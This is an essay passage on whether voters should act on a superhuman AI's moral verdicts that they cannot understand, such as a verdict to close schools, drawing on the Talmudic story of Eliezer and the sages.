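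The voters' first defence is that the AI may be mistaken. Suppose it has given a thousand verdicts and 980 are right. The reasons for about twenty of the right verdicts (2%) are beyond human understanding. Suppose also that nobody can make sense of the reasons for any of the twenty wrong verdicts, because there is nothing there to understand. People then cannot follow about forty verdicts, and about half of those are wrong, even though the AI is right 98% of the time overall.

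This defence gets weaker as the AI gets cleverer. If people can't follow 10% of its correct verdicts, then the verdicts nobody can follow include 98 correct ones and still 20 wrong ones, so the AI is right about 83% of the time even there. When voters fail to understand a verdict, the reason is then more likely to be their own limits than the AI's error. The calculation also assumes that people never accept a bad argument, which is optimistic when a superhuman AI is making it. And if the voters concede that the AI is right about schools, they lose this defence, as the sages did.

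Their second defence is that a country needs a settled way to make its laws. If parliament closed the schools because of an explanation nobody could check, the next company with a powerful AI could present its commercial interests as moral discoveries. This danger is greater than the one the sages faced, because heaven had no commercial interests and people can build as many AIs as they can afford. The danger is a good reason never to give an AI's verdicts the force of law.

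It is a much worse reason to keep the schools open. Eliezer's colleagues could have voted with him without changing their procedure, and the voters can likewise close the schools by an ordinary referendum, which would leave the next parliament just as free to ignore the next AI. The voters might still worry about the precedent of changing the law for reasons they cannot state. But they would have to weigh that worry against the harm to every child who starts school in the meantime, and those children have no vote. Nissim of Gerona called the rare mistake worth bearing, but he had in mind people who had accepted the law that the sages were interpreting.

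The third defence, that the decision makes itself right, hardly works here, since a vote cannot make a harmful thing harmless to a child. Bengio might say that our values are our own truth and that no machine can correct them. But "our" includes the children, whom nobody has consulted.

If the AI condemned the chimpanzees' cages in equally obscure terms, a society could close them and open sanctuaries fairly cheaply. People would have stopped a serious wrong if the AI was right, and visitors would have lost a day out if it was wrong. Yudkowsky's rule that a "stop" deserves more trust than a "do this" fits this case well but fits the schools badly, because closing them would leave many children unable to read and many parents unable to work. Whether to act on a verdict depends on how much people would lose by acting on a false one and by ignoring a true one, however the AI phrases it.

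Voters who are unsure about the schools have choices besides obeying and refusing. They could shorten the school day or try another arrangement in a few towns. They could also ask the AI to predict something people can check even if they can't follow its reasons. If it thinks schools do lasting damage, it should be able to predict how former pupils will differ at thirty from people who stayed at home. A run of accurate predictions would show that the AI knows something about schools that people do not, but not by itself that the effects are as wrong as the AI believes.

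Parents in the losing 10% would be in a position like Eliezer's. If school is compulsory, the state will fine them for keeping their children at home. The majority can say the fines protect the children if it thinks the AI is mistaken, but if it concedes that the AI is right, it would be punishing parents for refusing to do what it admits is wrong.
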